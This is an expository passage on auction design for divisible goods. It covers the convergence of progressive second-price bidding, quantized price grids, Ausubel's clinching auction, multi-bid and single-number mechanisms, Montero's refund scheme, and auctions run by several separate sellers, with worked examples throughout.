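In published simulations of the PSP auction, bidders who keep responding to each other's bids reach an equilibrium, even when their messages arrive late. But the proofs of convergence require either a large enough fee for each bid or a fixed list of allowed prices.

### The bidding loop

Lazar and Semret give each bidder a software agent that starts with an empty bid and then repeats three steps:

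1. Compute the honest reply to the latest bids it has seen, using their recipe.
2. Send that reply only if it would raise the bidder's utility by more than ε.
3. Wait about a second and start again.

The agents bid in no fixed order. An agent places a new bid only if it would gain more than the threshold ε by doing so. Bidding stops when no agent can gain more than ε by changing its own bid, which is an ε-Nash equilibrium.

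The two identical bidders from earlier each have a marginal value of 15 − 0.15z and compete for 100 units with a reserve price of 2. Here ε is 5. The first bidder sees only the reserve and asks for 86.33 units at 2.05. The second outbids it with a request for 86 units at 2.10, which leaves the first with 14. The first replies with a request for 85.67 units at 2.15. Each bid is for a third of a unit less than the last, at a price 0.05 higher, and the latest bidder always gets the larger share. After 98 bids, the second bidder holds 54 units and the first holds 46. The first stops there because outbidding its rival would gain it only 4.8, which is less than ε.

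The fee determines how long this climb takes and how close it gets to an equal split, which would be worth 1,125:

| Fee (ε) | Bids sent | Final split | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 | 60–40 | 15 |
| 5 | 98 | 54–46 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 1,062 | 51.3–48.7 | 0.24 |

When the fee ε is cut to a tenth, the bidding takes more than ten times as many bids. If bidders actually pay ε for each bid, the total they pay therefore rises as the fee falls, from 400 to 490 to 531 in the three cases.

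### Does the bidding have to stop?

Lazar and Semret proved in 1998 that an equilibrium exists, but wrote only that their bidding loop would end at one "if it converges at all." Jia and Caines credit the later journal version of the 1998 paper with showing that the bidding converges at a rate inversely proportional to ε, which roughly matches the table. Blazek and colleagues write more cautiously that convergence is known when ε is large enough and that the method may otherwise fail to converge.

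A new bid helps its sender by at least ε but can hurt the other bidders by more than that. Total value can therefore fall from one bid to the next, so a proof that the bidding stops can't rely on total value always rising.

Repeated bidding provably settles down in some related markets. *Convergence of Pacing Dynamics in Second-Price Auction Markets* (2026) studies advertisers with budgets, who scale their bids up or down to control their spending. It gives conditions under which their replies form a contraction, meaning that each round of replies brings any two sets of bids closer together by at least a fixed fraction. The bidding then converges whether the advertisers update together or at different times. In one of the paper's models, having many competitors with similar bids on each type of item is enough to ensure convergence.

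Honest replies in the PSP auction aren't a contraction, even in the two-bidder example. If one bidder's request changes by a unit, the other's reply also changes by a unit, so differences between bids don't shrink. The PSP auction can also stop at many different sets of bids, whereas a contraction has only one resting point.

### The 1998 simulations

Lazar and Semret tested the bidding loop with 2 to 96 bidders competing for 100 units. They ran each of 11 population sizes ten times, drawing new valuations for every run from the same ranges that Blazek and colleagues later used for their 100 buyers. Every bidder had a budget of 100 and could bid at most once a second, and the fee was 5.

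Bidders sent an average of 11.9 bids each before the auction settled. The total number of bids grew roughly with the square of the number of bidders, I, and Lazar and Semret compare it to the curve I + I²/10. That curve gives about 1,018 bids for 96 bidders, or 10.6 each, and even fewer per bidder for smaller groups, so it must underestimate the count for some of the sizes they tested.

The time to settle grew more slowly than the number of bids, because the agents computed their replies in parallel. In small populations, adding bidders made the auction faster. Two similar bidders raise the price a little at a time, as in the example above. With ten bidders, the other nine have already pushed up the price by the time an agent bids again, so the agent raises its bid by more. In large populations, the number of bids outweighs this effect.

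Lazar and Semret also varied the fee between 0 and 100. As expected, higher fees reduced the number of bids and the total value. Their plots show between 80 and 200 bids, and total values between 1,935 and 1,965, so even the highest fee reduced total value by no more than about 1.5 percent.

They present this as support for their efficiency bound, but the line they plot is the maximum value minus 4√(εκ), which omits the theorem's factor Q. With Q = 100 included and demand as steep as their setup allows, the bound for a fee of 100 would permit a loss of about 2,530, more than the total value. The simulations are therefore better evidence for high fees than the theorem is.

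### Restricting prices to a grid

Another way to speed up the bidding is to allow only a fixed list of prices. Jia and Caines describe a quantized PSP auction that they developed with C. W. Qu in 2007. There is no bid fee, budgets are large enough not to matter, and all bidders submit new bids simultaneously in each round. Each bidder finds the point where its demand curve crosses its residual price schedule, moves to a neighboring price on the list, and asks for the quantity it would want at that price. The bid is still truthful, though it may not be quite optimal.

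Since the price determines the quantity, there are only finitely many possible sets of bids, so the process must eventually stop or repeat itself. If all the bidders have similar demand, it does so within five rounds, however many bidders or prices there are.

In 2008, Jia and Caines changed the rule to handle bidders with very different demand. Each bidder chooses the lower of the two neighboring prices when total requests fall short of the supply, and the higher one otherwise. If N bidders start at N different prices, they reach a common price within 2(N − 1) rounds.

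They usually need far fewer. Suppose demand curves are straight lines whose endpoints are drawn independently and uniformly at random. For any m of at least 3, Jia and Caines prove that the bidding ends within 2m − 1 rounds with a probability greater than

1 − (N − m + 1) exp(−2(m − 2)²α²/m),

where α is a positive number that depends on the highest opening price and the range of possible demand curves. If α were 0.5, for example, 40 bidders would settle within 39 rounds at least 99 percent of the time. In the two simulations they show, with 15 and 40 bidders, it took only two rounds.

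Jia and Caines (2009), in *Equilibria and convergence of auctions on networks*, went further with a version that always reaches the same common price, whatever the opening bids and mix of bidders. Caines (2012), in *A Mean Field Games Formulation of Network Based Auction Dynamics*, gives a theorem on this price and the number of rounds in the quantized auction. Under what he calls mild assumptions, the final price is the lowest one on the list at which total demand doesn't exceed supply. The number of rounds is at most one more than the number of listed prices at which demand exceeds supply.

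For the two bidders above, without a reserve, the market clears at 7.5. If the price list contains only whole numbers starting at 1, they settle at 8 within eight rounds. At that price, each asks for 46.67 units, which leaves 6.67 units unsold and reduces total value by about 52. With prices 0.2 apart, they settle at 7.6, which reduces the loss to about 10 but can take 38 rounds. The spacing of the list therefore involves the same trade-off between speed and efficiency as the bid fee.

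The seller also has reason to be wary of this rule, because at the final price every bidder gets all it asked for, so nobody pays anything unless the seller has set a reserve price. The quantized auction thus leads directly to the zero-revenue outcome that Blazek and colleagues had to construct with compromise bids.

### When messages arrive late

Real bidders on a network don't all act at the same moment, so Blazek and colleagues simulated the original loop 100 times with different random delays. They used their 100 buyers and a reserve price of 12, and this time kept the opening bids fixed.

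With the basic settings, a buyer checks the market about every 1.2 seconds on average, and a bid takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the seller. Most messages are faster, but a few take much longer, as when a network loses a message and has to resend it. A bid that was the best reply when the buyer sent it may therefore be out of date when it arrives, and a newer bid may arrive before it.

Blazek and colleagues then increased the message delays up to twentyfold. At the top of this range, a bid takes about 24 seconds on average, long enough for the buyer to check the market nearly 20 times. The auction still settled every time, and the average bid price and the buyers' total utility barely changed. The result surprised Blazek and colleagues, who don't offer a proof.

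Individual shares were less stable. For some buyers, the standard deviation of the value they received or the price they paid was more than 25. But no buyer's utility had a standard deviation above 1.3.

The two-bidder example shows how this can happen. Whoever bids second gets 54 units, and the other gets 46. The larger share is worth 60 more but costs 56 more, so the bidders' utilities are 443 and 439. Near an equilibrium, the last few units cost a bidder almost as much as they are worth to it, so gaining or losing them barely changes its utility.

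The reserve price probably helped too, because it left little room for payments to vary. Random opening bids might have produced more variation than random delays alone.

### Does it pay to be fast?

In a second experiment, Blazek and colleagues created 50 pairs of buyers with identical valuations. One buyer in each pair used the basic settings, while the other checked the market 17 times less often and had message delays 17 times as long. Over 100 runs, the paired buyers' final utilities were indistinguishable.

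The fast twin did better before the auction settled because it had positive utility for more of the time. In the two-bidder climb, the latest bid always wins the larger share. A fast bidder would keep that share until its slower rival replied, while a slow bidder would lose it almost immediately.

Speed therefore matters only when buyers use the good while they bid, as Lazar and Semret intended for bandwidth, rather than receiving it after the bidding ends. The advantage of speed could last indefinitely if the auction never settles.

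### When bidders come and go

That could happen if the set of bidders keeps changing, as it does in Maillé and Tuffin's *The Progressive Second Price Mechanism in a Stochastic Environment*.

Suppose the bidder with 54 units leaves. The other can now take most of the supply at the reserve price, so it changes its bid to 86.33 units at 2.05. If another identical bidder then arrives, the climb starts again and takes another 97 bids, or nearly 50 seconds if each bidder sends about one bid a second. Early in the climb, one bidder has 86 units and the other has 14, which wastes about 194 of the 1,125 in value available. If one of the bidders were replaced every minute, the auction would spend most of its time climbing, and its equilibrium would be a poor guide to how well it divides the good. One arrival should matter much less when there are many bidders.

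### Should a bidder look ahead?

Under the recipe, bidders choose each reply as if it will be the last. In the two-bidder climb, this assumption is wrong 97 times out of 98. If bidders actually pay the fee of 5, the first bidder spends 245 on bids and has a net utility of about 194.

The first bidder could do much better by opening with 50 units at 7.50, which is also a truthful bid. The second bidder's best truthful reply is 49.67 units at 7.55, and the auction ends after two bids. The first bidder's utility is then 457.5 after paying its fee. To find this bid, it has to guess where the market will clear, but the guess doesn't have to be exact, since opening with 55 units at 6.75 would still end the auction after four bids. By Maillé's result, a bidder could base its guess on the final bid prices of a previous auction.

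Looking ahead can also make a bidder less honest. The bluff described earlier, an opening bid of 60 units at 9, gives the first bidder a utility of 510 before fees, compared with 462.5 from opening honestly with 50 units. But if the second bidder also looked ahead, it could refuse to give way, and the first bidder would then have to decide whether to keep bluffing.

Blazek and colleagues leave such questions open, but they suggest two changes to the short-sighted rule. The first is to account for how long a bid will last, since a small improvement may not repay its fee if a rival is about to reply. The second is to consider sending a new bid when an earlier one may have been lost, even if the new bid isn't an improvement, because the longer a bid goes without arriving, the less likely it is to arrive soon.

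## Are there other ways to reach the same payments with less information?

In the PSP auction, bids are short, but bidders may have to revise them many times and can end up paying far less than the harm they cause. A seller who wants the full VCG payments without collecting full demand schedules can raise the price gradually and let bidders buy units as their rivals give them up. Other designs collect only a few points of each schedule, or one number per bidder, but have weaker guarantees. A seller can also collect the full schedules but charge everyone a single price and refund part of it.

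### Buying units as the price rises

Ausubel proposed an ascending auction for identical units in 2004. The seller calls out a rising price, and each bidder states how many units it wants at that price. A bidder can't increase its request as the price rises. When a bidder's rivals together want less than the whole supply, nobody else is competing for the rest, so the bidder buys it immediately at the current price. Ausubel calls this "clinching". The auction ends when total requests no longer exceed the supply.

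In the earlier four-unit sale, the marginal values were 10, 8 and 5 for A, 9, 6 and 3 for B, and 7, 4 and 2 for C. If everyone bids honestly, the auction goes like this:

| Price | A wants | B wants | C wants | Units clinched at this price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | none |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | none |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | none |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | one by A |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | one by B |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | one by A, one by C |

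When the price reaches 4, B and C together want only three of the four units, so A buys one at that price. A buys its second unit at 6 and pays 10 in total, while B pays 5 and C pays 6. These are the same as the VCG payments.

The payments match because a bidder clinches its z-th unit at the price where its rivals stop competing for it, which is P(z), the height of the residual price schedule at z. The seller therefore traces each bidder's residual price schedule as the auction runs and never has to recompute the allocation with a bidder excluded.

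The rule also works for a divisible good. Take the two bidders from earlier who paid nothing in the PSP auction, A and B, who each have a marginal value of 20 − 0.2z and compete for 100 units. At a price of p, each wants 100 − 5p units, so each has clinched the 5p units that the other no longer wants. The market clears at a price of 10, when each has 50 units and has paid

∫₀¹⁰ 5p dp = 250,

which is the full VCG payment.

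### What the seller learns

Winners never reveal how much they value the units they win, only that each is worth more than the final price. In the four-unit sale, the seller finds out that A values a third unit at 5, but not that its first two are worth 10 and 8. The seller does learn the values of the losing units, which are all it needs to calculate the payments.

Ausubel gives an example of why winners might not want to reveal their values. Suppose a company values a spectrum license at $1 billion and its closest rival values it at $100 million. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the company would have to bid the full $1 billion. The newspapers could accuse the government of giving the license away, and equipment suppliers would know how much the company could afford to pay them. The seller would also be tempted to insert a fake bid of $997 million. In an auction with a rising price,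 the winner reveals only that it values the license at more than $100 million.

An ordinary ascending auction offers the same privacy, but if everyone pays the final price, bidders again have a reason to reduce their demand. Ausubel gives an example loosely based on an early US spectrum auction. Five identical licenses are for sale, and the largest bidder values its first three at 123, 113 and 103 million dollars. It can stop at a price of 75 million with two licenses, for a gain of 86 million, or continue to 85 million and win three, for a gain of 84 million. It therefore stops, and the third license goes to a bidder who values it at only 85 million. Under the clinching rule, the largest bidder wins all three licenses, paying 65, 75 and 85 million, for a gain of 114 million. The seller also earns 10 million more in this example, though the clinching rule doesn't always raise revenue.

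In the real auction, five nearly identical licenses each sold for exactly $80 million. The government hadn't required a single price, but prices tend to converge when bidders can switch between identical items.

### When is honest bidding safe?

Bidders in this auction bid honestly if, at every price, they ask for the quantity they want at that price. Ausubel proves that honest bidding is a dominant strategy when the seller tells bidders only whether the auction is still open.

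Honest bidding is still an equilibrium if bidders can see each other's requests, or even just the total, when marginal values are private and never rise. Ausubel calls it an ex post perfect equilibrium, meaning that at any point in the auction, whatever has happened so far, a bidder who knew everyone's values would still want to bid honestly, as long as the others did so from then on.

Honesty isn't dominant in this case, because rivals can react to what they see. Suppose two units are for sale, and A values the first at 10 and the second at 8. B asks for both but plans to settle for one as soon as A does. If A is honest, it asks for two units until the price reaches 8. Both bidders then settle for one, and A gains at most 2. If A asks for only one unit from the start, B does the same immediately, and A gets its unit for almost nothing. A dominant strategy has to be best against every plan,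 even one as strange as B's. In a sealed-bid auction, B couldn't make its bid depend on A's.

There can also be equilibria with much lower revenue. In another of Ausubel's examples, two units are for sale to a bidder who values them at 4 and 2 and a bidder who values them at 3 and 1. If both bid honestly, they win one unit each and pay 1 and 2. But it's also an equilibrium for each to ask for only one unit from the start and pay nothing. The sealed-bid VCG auction has the same low-revenue equilibrium, but there one can dismiss it because honest bidding dominates the strategies the bidders are using.

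Ausubel needs a longer argument for the ascending auction, working backward from the end. A bidder who wants only one more unit can't gain by quitting early. Given that, a bidder whose rival is down to one unit can't gain by cutting its own request from two to one early. The same reasoning applies to earlier cuts, until only honest bidding is left. The argument requires bidders to be uncertain enough about each other that any schedule of falling marginal values, up to some maximum, is possible. Otherwise, a dishonest request may make no difference at some prices.

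An ascending auction can also help with the generalized winner's curse, which often leaves the sealed-bid VCG auction without an efficient equilibrium when bidders have information about each other's values. Ausubel describes a version of clinching that resets the price to zero whenever a bidder drops out, so the remaining bidders can take the exit into account. This version has an efficient equilibrium if each bidder places the same value on every unit it can use, and the bidders are symmetric except in how many units they can use. Ausubel warns, though, that resetting the price gives bidders new ways to manipulate the auction.

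### How many rounds does it take?

In practice, sellers raise the price in rounds, partly because a bidder with a bad connection could miss the moment when a continuously rising price passed the bidder's value. Ausubel and Cramton report that bidders rarely get less than ten minutes per round and sometimes get more than an hour. Large price increases shorten the auction but make ties more likely and can leave units with the wrong bidder.

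A seller can avoid most of this trade-off by letting bidders state their demand at every price within a round's range. If a round raises the price from 90 to 100, for example, a bidder can say it will cut its request from five units to three at 94. According to Ausubel and Cramton, auctions of ten or more products that allow such bids take about ten rounds and finish in a day, while some early spectrum and electricity auctions took weeks or months.

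### Sending several points at once

Maillé and Tuffin's multi-bid auction has only one round. In *Pricing the Internet with Multi-Bid Auctions*, each user sends several pairs of a quantity and a unit price, and the network uses them to calculate the shares and second-price charges.

The seller takes each pair to mean that every unit up to that quantity is worth at least that price. If a bidder's pairs all lie on its demand curve, they form a staircase that touches the curve at those points and lies below it elsewhere. The seller divides the good as if the staircases were the true demand curves and charges each bidder the exclusion-compensation payment.

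Take the firm from the PSP section with a marginal value of 15 − 0.15z, and suppose it sends five honest points:

| Quantity | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 13.5 | 10.5 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

The staircase understates what most units are worth, so the firm may miss some units it would have liked to buy, but its loss is limited. Suppose the first unit it fails to win is on the step between 50 and 70 units, where it reported a value of 4.5. That unit and all later ones must cost at least 4.5. Units beyond 70 are worth less than 4.5 to the firm, so it loses only on units within this step, and on each it loses at most the difference between the unit's true value to the firm and 4.5.

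In general, if the firm's points are (q₁, p₁), (q₂, p₂) and so on, with q₀ = 0, a lie can gain it at most the largest of the areas

∫ [θ′(z) − pₘ] dz, from qₘ₋₁ to qₘ,

or the area under the curve beyond the last point, if that is larger. Here, each of the 20-unit steps has an area of 0.15 × 20²/2 = 30. If the firm sends ten points, spaced 10 units apart, the limit is 7.5. Halving the spacing cuts the possible gain to a quarter.

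This limit holds whatever the rivals do, and the firm doesn't have to see their bids. Against the rival that might ask for all 100 units at either 3 or 9, every PSP bid could lose the firm at least 30. With the five points above, the firm wins 70 units at a price of 3 or 30 units at 9, and loses only 7.5 in each case.

By the same reasoning, if every bidder reports its points honestly, the total value falls short of the maximum by at most the sum of the bidders' largest gaps.

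Revenue is also closer to the VCG level, because the points include quantities that the bidder doesn't expect to win. If A and B each send five points at the quantities above, they get 50 units each and pay 160. With ten points they pay 200, while the full VCG payment is 250. *Multi-bid versus pregressive second price auctions in a stochastic environment* reports improvements, including lower complexity, when users come and go, both while the market is adjusting and after it has settled. Since users don't have to respond to each other, a new arrival doesn't start another long series of bids.

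### One number per bidder

Frank Kelly proposed an even simpler rule for networks in 1997. Each buyer names the total it will pay, and the seller divides the good in proportion to these sums, so everyone pays the same unit price. The division is efficient if buyers take the price as given. If they anticipate their own effect on the price, the total value in equilibrium can fall to 75 percent of the maximum, but no lower.

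Johari and Tsitsiklis (2009), in *Efficiency of Scalar-Parameterized Mechanisms*, prove that this is the best guarantee available from a large class of rules in which each bidder submits one number and all face a single price. The fully efficient single-price rules of Caragiannis and colleagues must therefore fall outside that class. The class includes only smooth rules, because otherwise a bidder could encode its entire demand schedule in the digits of one number.

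The guarantee can disappear when buyers need capacity on several links at once. Yang and Hajek (2007), in *VCG-Kelly Mechanisms for Allocation of Divisible Goods*, give an example, shown here with 81 links. One long-distance buyer needs the same amount of capacity on every link and values the full capacity of all 81 at 9. Each link also has a local buyer who values that link's full capacity at 1. Giving everything to the local buyers would produce a value of 81. But under Kelly's rule, the long-distance buyer gets 90 percent of every link in equilibrium, and the total value is only 16.2. Outbidding the long-distance buyer on one link frees capacity on all of them, so each local buyer leaves the bidding to the others.

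Both papers solve this by still asking each bidder for a single number but charging different bidders different prices. The seller chooses a family of made-up valuations in advance, and each bidder's number determines which one the seller uses for that bidder. For example, the seller might treat a bidder that sends w as if it valued x units at w ln x, with a marginal value of w/x. The seller then runs the VCG mechanism on these made-up valuations. Yang and Hajek call this a VCG-Kelly mechanism, while Johari and Tsitsiklis call a more general version scalar strategy VCG.

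A surrogate can differ greatly from a bidder's true schedule and still lead to the efficient division. When A and B divide 100 units efficiently, each gets 50 and has a marginal value of 10. If each sends w = 500, its surrogate marginal value at 50 units is 500/50 = 10, which matches the true value. At 25 units the surrogate gives 20 when the true value is 15, and at 100 units it gives 5 when the true value is zero. The seller still chooses 50–50 because the two surrogate marginal values are equal at that division.

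Neither bidder wants to change its number. As in the original VCG proof, A's utility is its true value plus B's reported value, minus an amount A can't affect. A has 50 units. One more would be worth 10 to A but would reduce B's reported value by 10, so A already has the share it wants. The same argument applies to any number of bidders and to any surrogate family that lets a bidder report any positive marginal value at any quantity. An efficient Nash equilibrium therefore always exists.

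This isn't a dominant strategy, because A has to know roughly how much it will win before it can choose the right number. If B sent a different number, A would want a different share, and 500 would no longer match its marginal value at that share. Yang and Hajek leave the question of how bidders would find the equilibrium to later work.

### The payments depend on the surrogate

The seller uses the surrogate to calculate B's loss, so the result may differ from B's real loss. With the logarithmic surrogate, A pays 500 × (ln 100 − ln 50), or about 347, although B really loses 250.

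Yang and Hajek consider a family in which the surrogate marginal value is w/x^α. A higher α makes it fall faster, so the seller counts the extra units that B would have received without A as worth less. For A and B, this gives:

| α | Each bidder's payment | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 414 | 828 |
| 1 (logarithm) | 347 | 693 |
| 2 | 250 | 500 |
| 5 | 117 | 234 |

The division is the same in every row. The match with the VCG payment at α = 2 is a coincidence of this example. Yang and Hajek prove that as α approaches zero, every winner's unit price approaches the market-clearing price, and that as α grows without limit, payments approach zero. A seller can therefore choose almost any revenue between those extremes without changing the efficient equilibrium. But it would need the full schedules to know which choice matches the real harm.

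### When the equilibrium is a bluff

Some equilibria are inefficient. Johari and Tsitsiklis describe a bluff in which one user claims such a high marginal value that the others give up. With the logarithmic surrogate, A could send 2,000, reporting a marginal value of 20 even at 100 units, while B sends zero. A gets everything and pays nothing, because B reported no value for the good. To get any units, B would have to pay 20 for the first and more for later ones, and no unit is worth more than 20 to it. Neither gains by changing its number, but the total value is 1,000 instead of 1,500.

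The bluff works only because A never has to pay the price it has named. Johari and Tsitsiklis show that every equilibrium is efficient if at least two users have infinite marginal values at zero, meaning they will pay any price for a small enough amount. Such users always hold something, so A would have to pay the marginal value it claimed to take its last units from them. At least two are needed because a single one could bluff in the same way.

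Real buyers may not be this eager. Yang and Hajek suggest that the seller add two fictitious buyers to each link, each with a valuation of ε ln x for some small ε. They prove that if every link has two such buyers, real or fictitious, equilibria are efficient, and that there is only one equilibrium if the efficient division is unique.

Johari and Tsitsiklis contrast this with Semret's 1999 version of two-number bidding for networks. That version has an approximately efficient equilibrium, but no stated conditions under which all equilibria are efficient. The PSP auction has a similar problem, as the opening bluff of 60 units at 9 showed.

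### Refunding part of a single price

Montero (2008), in *A Simple Auction Mechanism for the Optimal Allocation of the Commons*, starts with a regulator that wants to sell pollution permits but doesn't know what it would cost firms to pollute less. The firms' own estimates can be misleading. Before the US began trading sulfur dioxide permits, the Environmental Protection Agency surveyed polluters about their costs. According to Requate, Camacho-Cuena and colleagues (2019), in *Tell the Truth or Not?*, the firms overstated or overestimated these costs, and the agency set the emissions limit much too high.

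Montero's auction doesn't shorten the bids, because each firm still submits a full demand schedule. But it replaces the VCG calculation with an ordinary single-price auction followed by a refund. With one firm, it works like this:

1. The firm reports its demand for permits at every price.
2. The regulator issues L permits, where L is the quantity at which the reported value of one more permit equals the damage from one more unit of pollution, D′(L).
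3. The firm pays D′(L) for each permit.
4. The regulator returns a fraction of the money, β = 1 − D(L)/(D′(L)L), where D(L) is the total damage.

The firm first pays D′(L)L, and the refund lowers its net payment to D(L), which equals the damage it causes. Since the firm bears both this damage and its own cost of reducing pollution, it wants the same number of permits that a regulator who knew its costs would choose. It gets that number by reporting honestly.

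The refund is needed because each extra unit of pollution usually does more harm than the last. If marginal damage is 0.2L and the firm buys 50 permits, it pays 10 for each, or 500, but the total damage is only 250. Without a refund, the firm would understate its demand to lower the price. If the regulator returned all the money, the firm would overstate its demand. Returning exactly half means the firm pays for the damage it causes, so it has no reason to misstate its demand. If every unit of pollution does the same harm, the right refund is zero, and the permits work like a simple pollution tax.

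With several firms, each firm's refund depends on its own residual damage function, which accounts for the other firms' reported demand. For a fixed supply, this function is the residual price schedule, and the refund is the difference between what the firm would pay at the clearing price for all its units and the area under the schedule. In the four-unit sale, at a single price of 6, A would pay 12, B 6 and C 6. Refunds of 2, 1 and 0 reduce these to the VCG payments of 10, 5 and 6. Truth-telling is a dominant strategy for the same reason as in the VCG mechanism.

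Montero finds that the refunds shrink quickly as the number of firms grows. If n bidders with marginal values of 20 − 0.2z share 100 units, each gets back 1/(2(n − 1)²) of its payment. That is half with two bidders, an eighth with three and less than one percent with ten. Montero also shows that reporting its true combined demand remains a dominant strategy for a cartel that bids as one firm, although the cartel pays less in total than its members would if they bid separately.

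Requate and colleagues tested the refunds in a laboratory with 623 students, who played firms in industries of one, two or three. Each firm had to report its maximum emissions, which only it knew. Players overstated them when permits were free, understated them when they had to pay the full price, and almost always told the truth with Montero's refunds. But in industries with two or three firms, charging the full price was just as efficient. Players there understated their maximum emissions only slightly, because one firm's report had little effect on what it paid.

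The table compares these designs with the PSP auction. The last column shows what A pays for its 50 units when it competes with B for 100 units.

| Design | Each bidder sends | Rounds | Guarantee for honest bidders | Efficiency | A pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinching | A quantity at each price, until the market clears | About ten in practice | Ex post perfect equilibrium; dominant if bidders can't see requests | Full, if all are honest | 250 |
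| Multi-bid | Several quantities and prices | One | Within the largest gap of the best result, whatever rivals do | Loss of at most the sum of the largest gaps | 160 with five points, 200 with ten |
| PSP | One quantity and one price | Many; about 12 bids each in the 1998 simulations | Within ε of the best reply to rivals' current bids | Loss of at most 4Q√(εκ) in a truthful equilibrium, under certain conditions | 0 in the equilibrium described earlier |
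| VCG-Kelly and scalar strategy VCG | One number | One, if bidders already know the equilibrium | Nash equilibrium; the report is accurate at one quantity | Full in at least one equilibrium, and in all if two bidders always want some of the good | Between 0 and 500, depending on the surrogate |
| Montero's refunds | A full demand schedule | One | Dominant strategy | Full | 250 |

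## What changes when several sellers run separate auctions?

When several sellers run separate auctions, each seller calculates a buyer's charge from the bids it receives, so the charge may be more or less than the harm the buyer does to the whole market. The buyer also has to decide how to spread its bids across sellers. If it is buying a route through a network, it needs the same amount of capacity from every seller on the route. If the sellers offer perfect substitutes, only the total amount it gets matters.

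### Buying capacity along a route

Lazar and Semret also study a network in which every link sells its own capacity in a separate PSP auction. The links may have different owners, so each auction uses only the bids it receives. A buyer sending data over several links can send only as much as the tightest link allows. If it wins aˡ units on link l and pays cˡ for them, its utility is

u = θ(smallest aˡ on its route) − Σ cˡ.

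They prove that a buyer never loses by sending the same bid to every link on its route and bidding nothing elsewhere, whatever its rivals do. To see why, start with any set of bids and change them in two steps:

1. Cut every quantity to the smallest amount the buyer is winning on any link of its route. Its value stays the same because only the smallest amount counts, and its payments can only fall.
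2. Raise every price to the highest price it has named on the route. It still wins everything it asks for. Its payments don't change, because they depend on the quantity it wins and on its rivals' bids.

The buyer can therefore treat the route as a single good. For each quantity, it adds up the cost of the next unit on each link. Suppose the firm with a marginal value of 15 − 0.15z needs two links, each with 100 units and a reserve price of 1. A rival on the first link bids for 60 units at 4 each, and a rival on the second bids for 80 units at 3 each.

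| Units taken | Price on link 1 | Price on link 2 | Price of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 20 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Next 20 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Last 60 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The firm's marginal value falls to 7 at 53.33 units. With ε = 5, it reduces that quantity by a third of a unit, as it would in a single auction, and bids for 53 units at 7.05 on both links. It pays 92 on the first link and 119 on the second.

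Lazar and Semret's existence proof still works when this combined schedule replaces the single staircase. If demand is elastic and every link has a positive reserve price, for any ε > 0 there is an ε-Nash equilibrium in which every buyer bids truthfully and sends the same bid to each link on its route. The theorem assumes that buyers have already chosen their routes. Lazar and Semret point out that real buyers could also change routes in response to each other, which would make this auction part of a larger game.

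The equilibrium may be inefficient, which the theorem does not rule out. Suppose two links have 100 units each and a reserve price of 0.5. A long-distance buyer needs both links and has a marginal value of 10 − 0.01z at quantity z. Each link also has a local buyer with a marginal value of 6 − 0.01z. Giving all the capacity to the local buyers would produce a value of 1,100, compared with 950 if the long-distance buyer received it all.

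But suppose the long-distance buyer arrives first and, with ε = 5, bids about 9 per unit for 99.5 units on both links. A local buyer would have to pay about 9 per unit for units worth at most 6 each to it, and the leftover half unit is too small to justify a new bid. The long-distance buyer therefore keeps its 99.5 units at the reserve price, and total value is only about 946.

Each link overstates the harm of taking a unit from the long-distance buyer by counting that buyer's full marginal value. If a local buyer took a unit, the long-distance buyer would no longer need the matching unit on the other link, which is worth about 6 to the other local buyer, so the real harm would be about 3. As in Yang and Hajek's example with Kelly's rule, the local buyers could outbid the long-distance buyer together, but neither can alone.

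A single operator that saw all the bids could avoid this problem. In *Auction-based allocation of routes in capacity-constrained networks* (2026), buyers bid for capacity between two endpoints instead of on each link. If the good is divisible and can travel over several paths at once, as gas or bandwidth can, the operator can find the best allocation by solving a linear program. Computers can do this quickly, so the operator can also calculate the VCG payments. The paper contrasts this with an earlier bandwidth auction by Belzarena and colleagues, who chose a first-price rule partly because they thought VCG payments could leave the network with no revenue.

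### When any seller will do

With perfect substitutes, a buyer's value depends on the total it receives, θ(a¹ + a² + …). On a route, the buyer adds up the prices of a given quantity. Here it adds up the quantities available at a given price. If seller j's rival bids leave Rⱼ(y) units for the buyer at a price of y, the total available is

R(y) = R₁(y) + R₂(y) + …

The combined price schedule P(z) is the lowest price at which R(y) reaches z.

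Suppose seller 1 has 60 units and a reserve price of 2, and a rival is asking for 40 of them at 7. Seller 2 has 40 units and a reserve price of 3, and another rival is asking for 20 of them at 12. To the firm with a marginal value of 15 − 0.15z, these auctions look like one staircase:

| Units | Seller | Price per unit |
|---|---|---|
| First 20 | 1 | 2 |
| Next 20 | 2 | 3 |
| Next 40 | 1 | 7 |
| Last 20 | 2 | 12 |

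The firm again wants 53 units in total, at a truthful price of 7.05. It buys 33 from seller 1 for 131 and 20 from seller 2 for 60, paying 191 altogether. If it bought 40 units from seller 1 and 13 from seller 2 instead, it would pay 219, because seven of its units would cost 7 each instead of 3.

The firm bids a price of 7.05 in both auctions because the last unit is worth the same to it whichever seller supplies it. It could bid a price just above 3 at seller 2 and get the same 20 units for the same payment, but that bid wouldn't be truthful.

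### Who has proved that this is the best reply?

An earlier proposal divided each buyer's purchases equally among sellers. Blocher and Harris (2021), in *An Equilibrium Analysis of a Secondary Mobile Data-Share Market*, imagine mobile phone customers selling their unused data to each other on a platform run by their provider. A buyer starts with the sellers who have the most data, picks the smallest group that can meet the buyer's demand in equal shares, and sends each of them the same bid. Keeping the group small reduces messages and fees.

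In one example, two sellers have 85 and 65 units, and five buyers want 50, 40, 26, 20 and 14. All five start at the larger seller. The three highest bidders stay there, the fourth moves to the smaller seller, and the lowest bidder, who wants 50 units, buys 25 from each. Every buyer gets the full amount they want because total demand equals the 150 units on offer.

Blocher and Harris present proofs that equal bids leave the buyer no worse off and that their strategy comes within ε of the best reply. Their argument closely follows Lazar and Semret's for routes, where any capacity above the smallest share is useless. It doesn't carry over to substitutes, because every unit adds to the buyer's total and one seller may be much cheaper than another.

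Suppose two sellers have 60 units each, and the firm above can buy them at 2 per unit from one and 8 from the other. It does best by taking all 60 from the cheaper seller, for a utility of 510. If it has to buy equal amounts from both, its utility can't exceed about 333. Equal shares would do no harm if the sellers' prices were already the same, and Blocher and Harris expect their buyers to push prices together. But their equilibrium result relies on these replies, so it has the same weakness.

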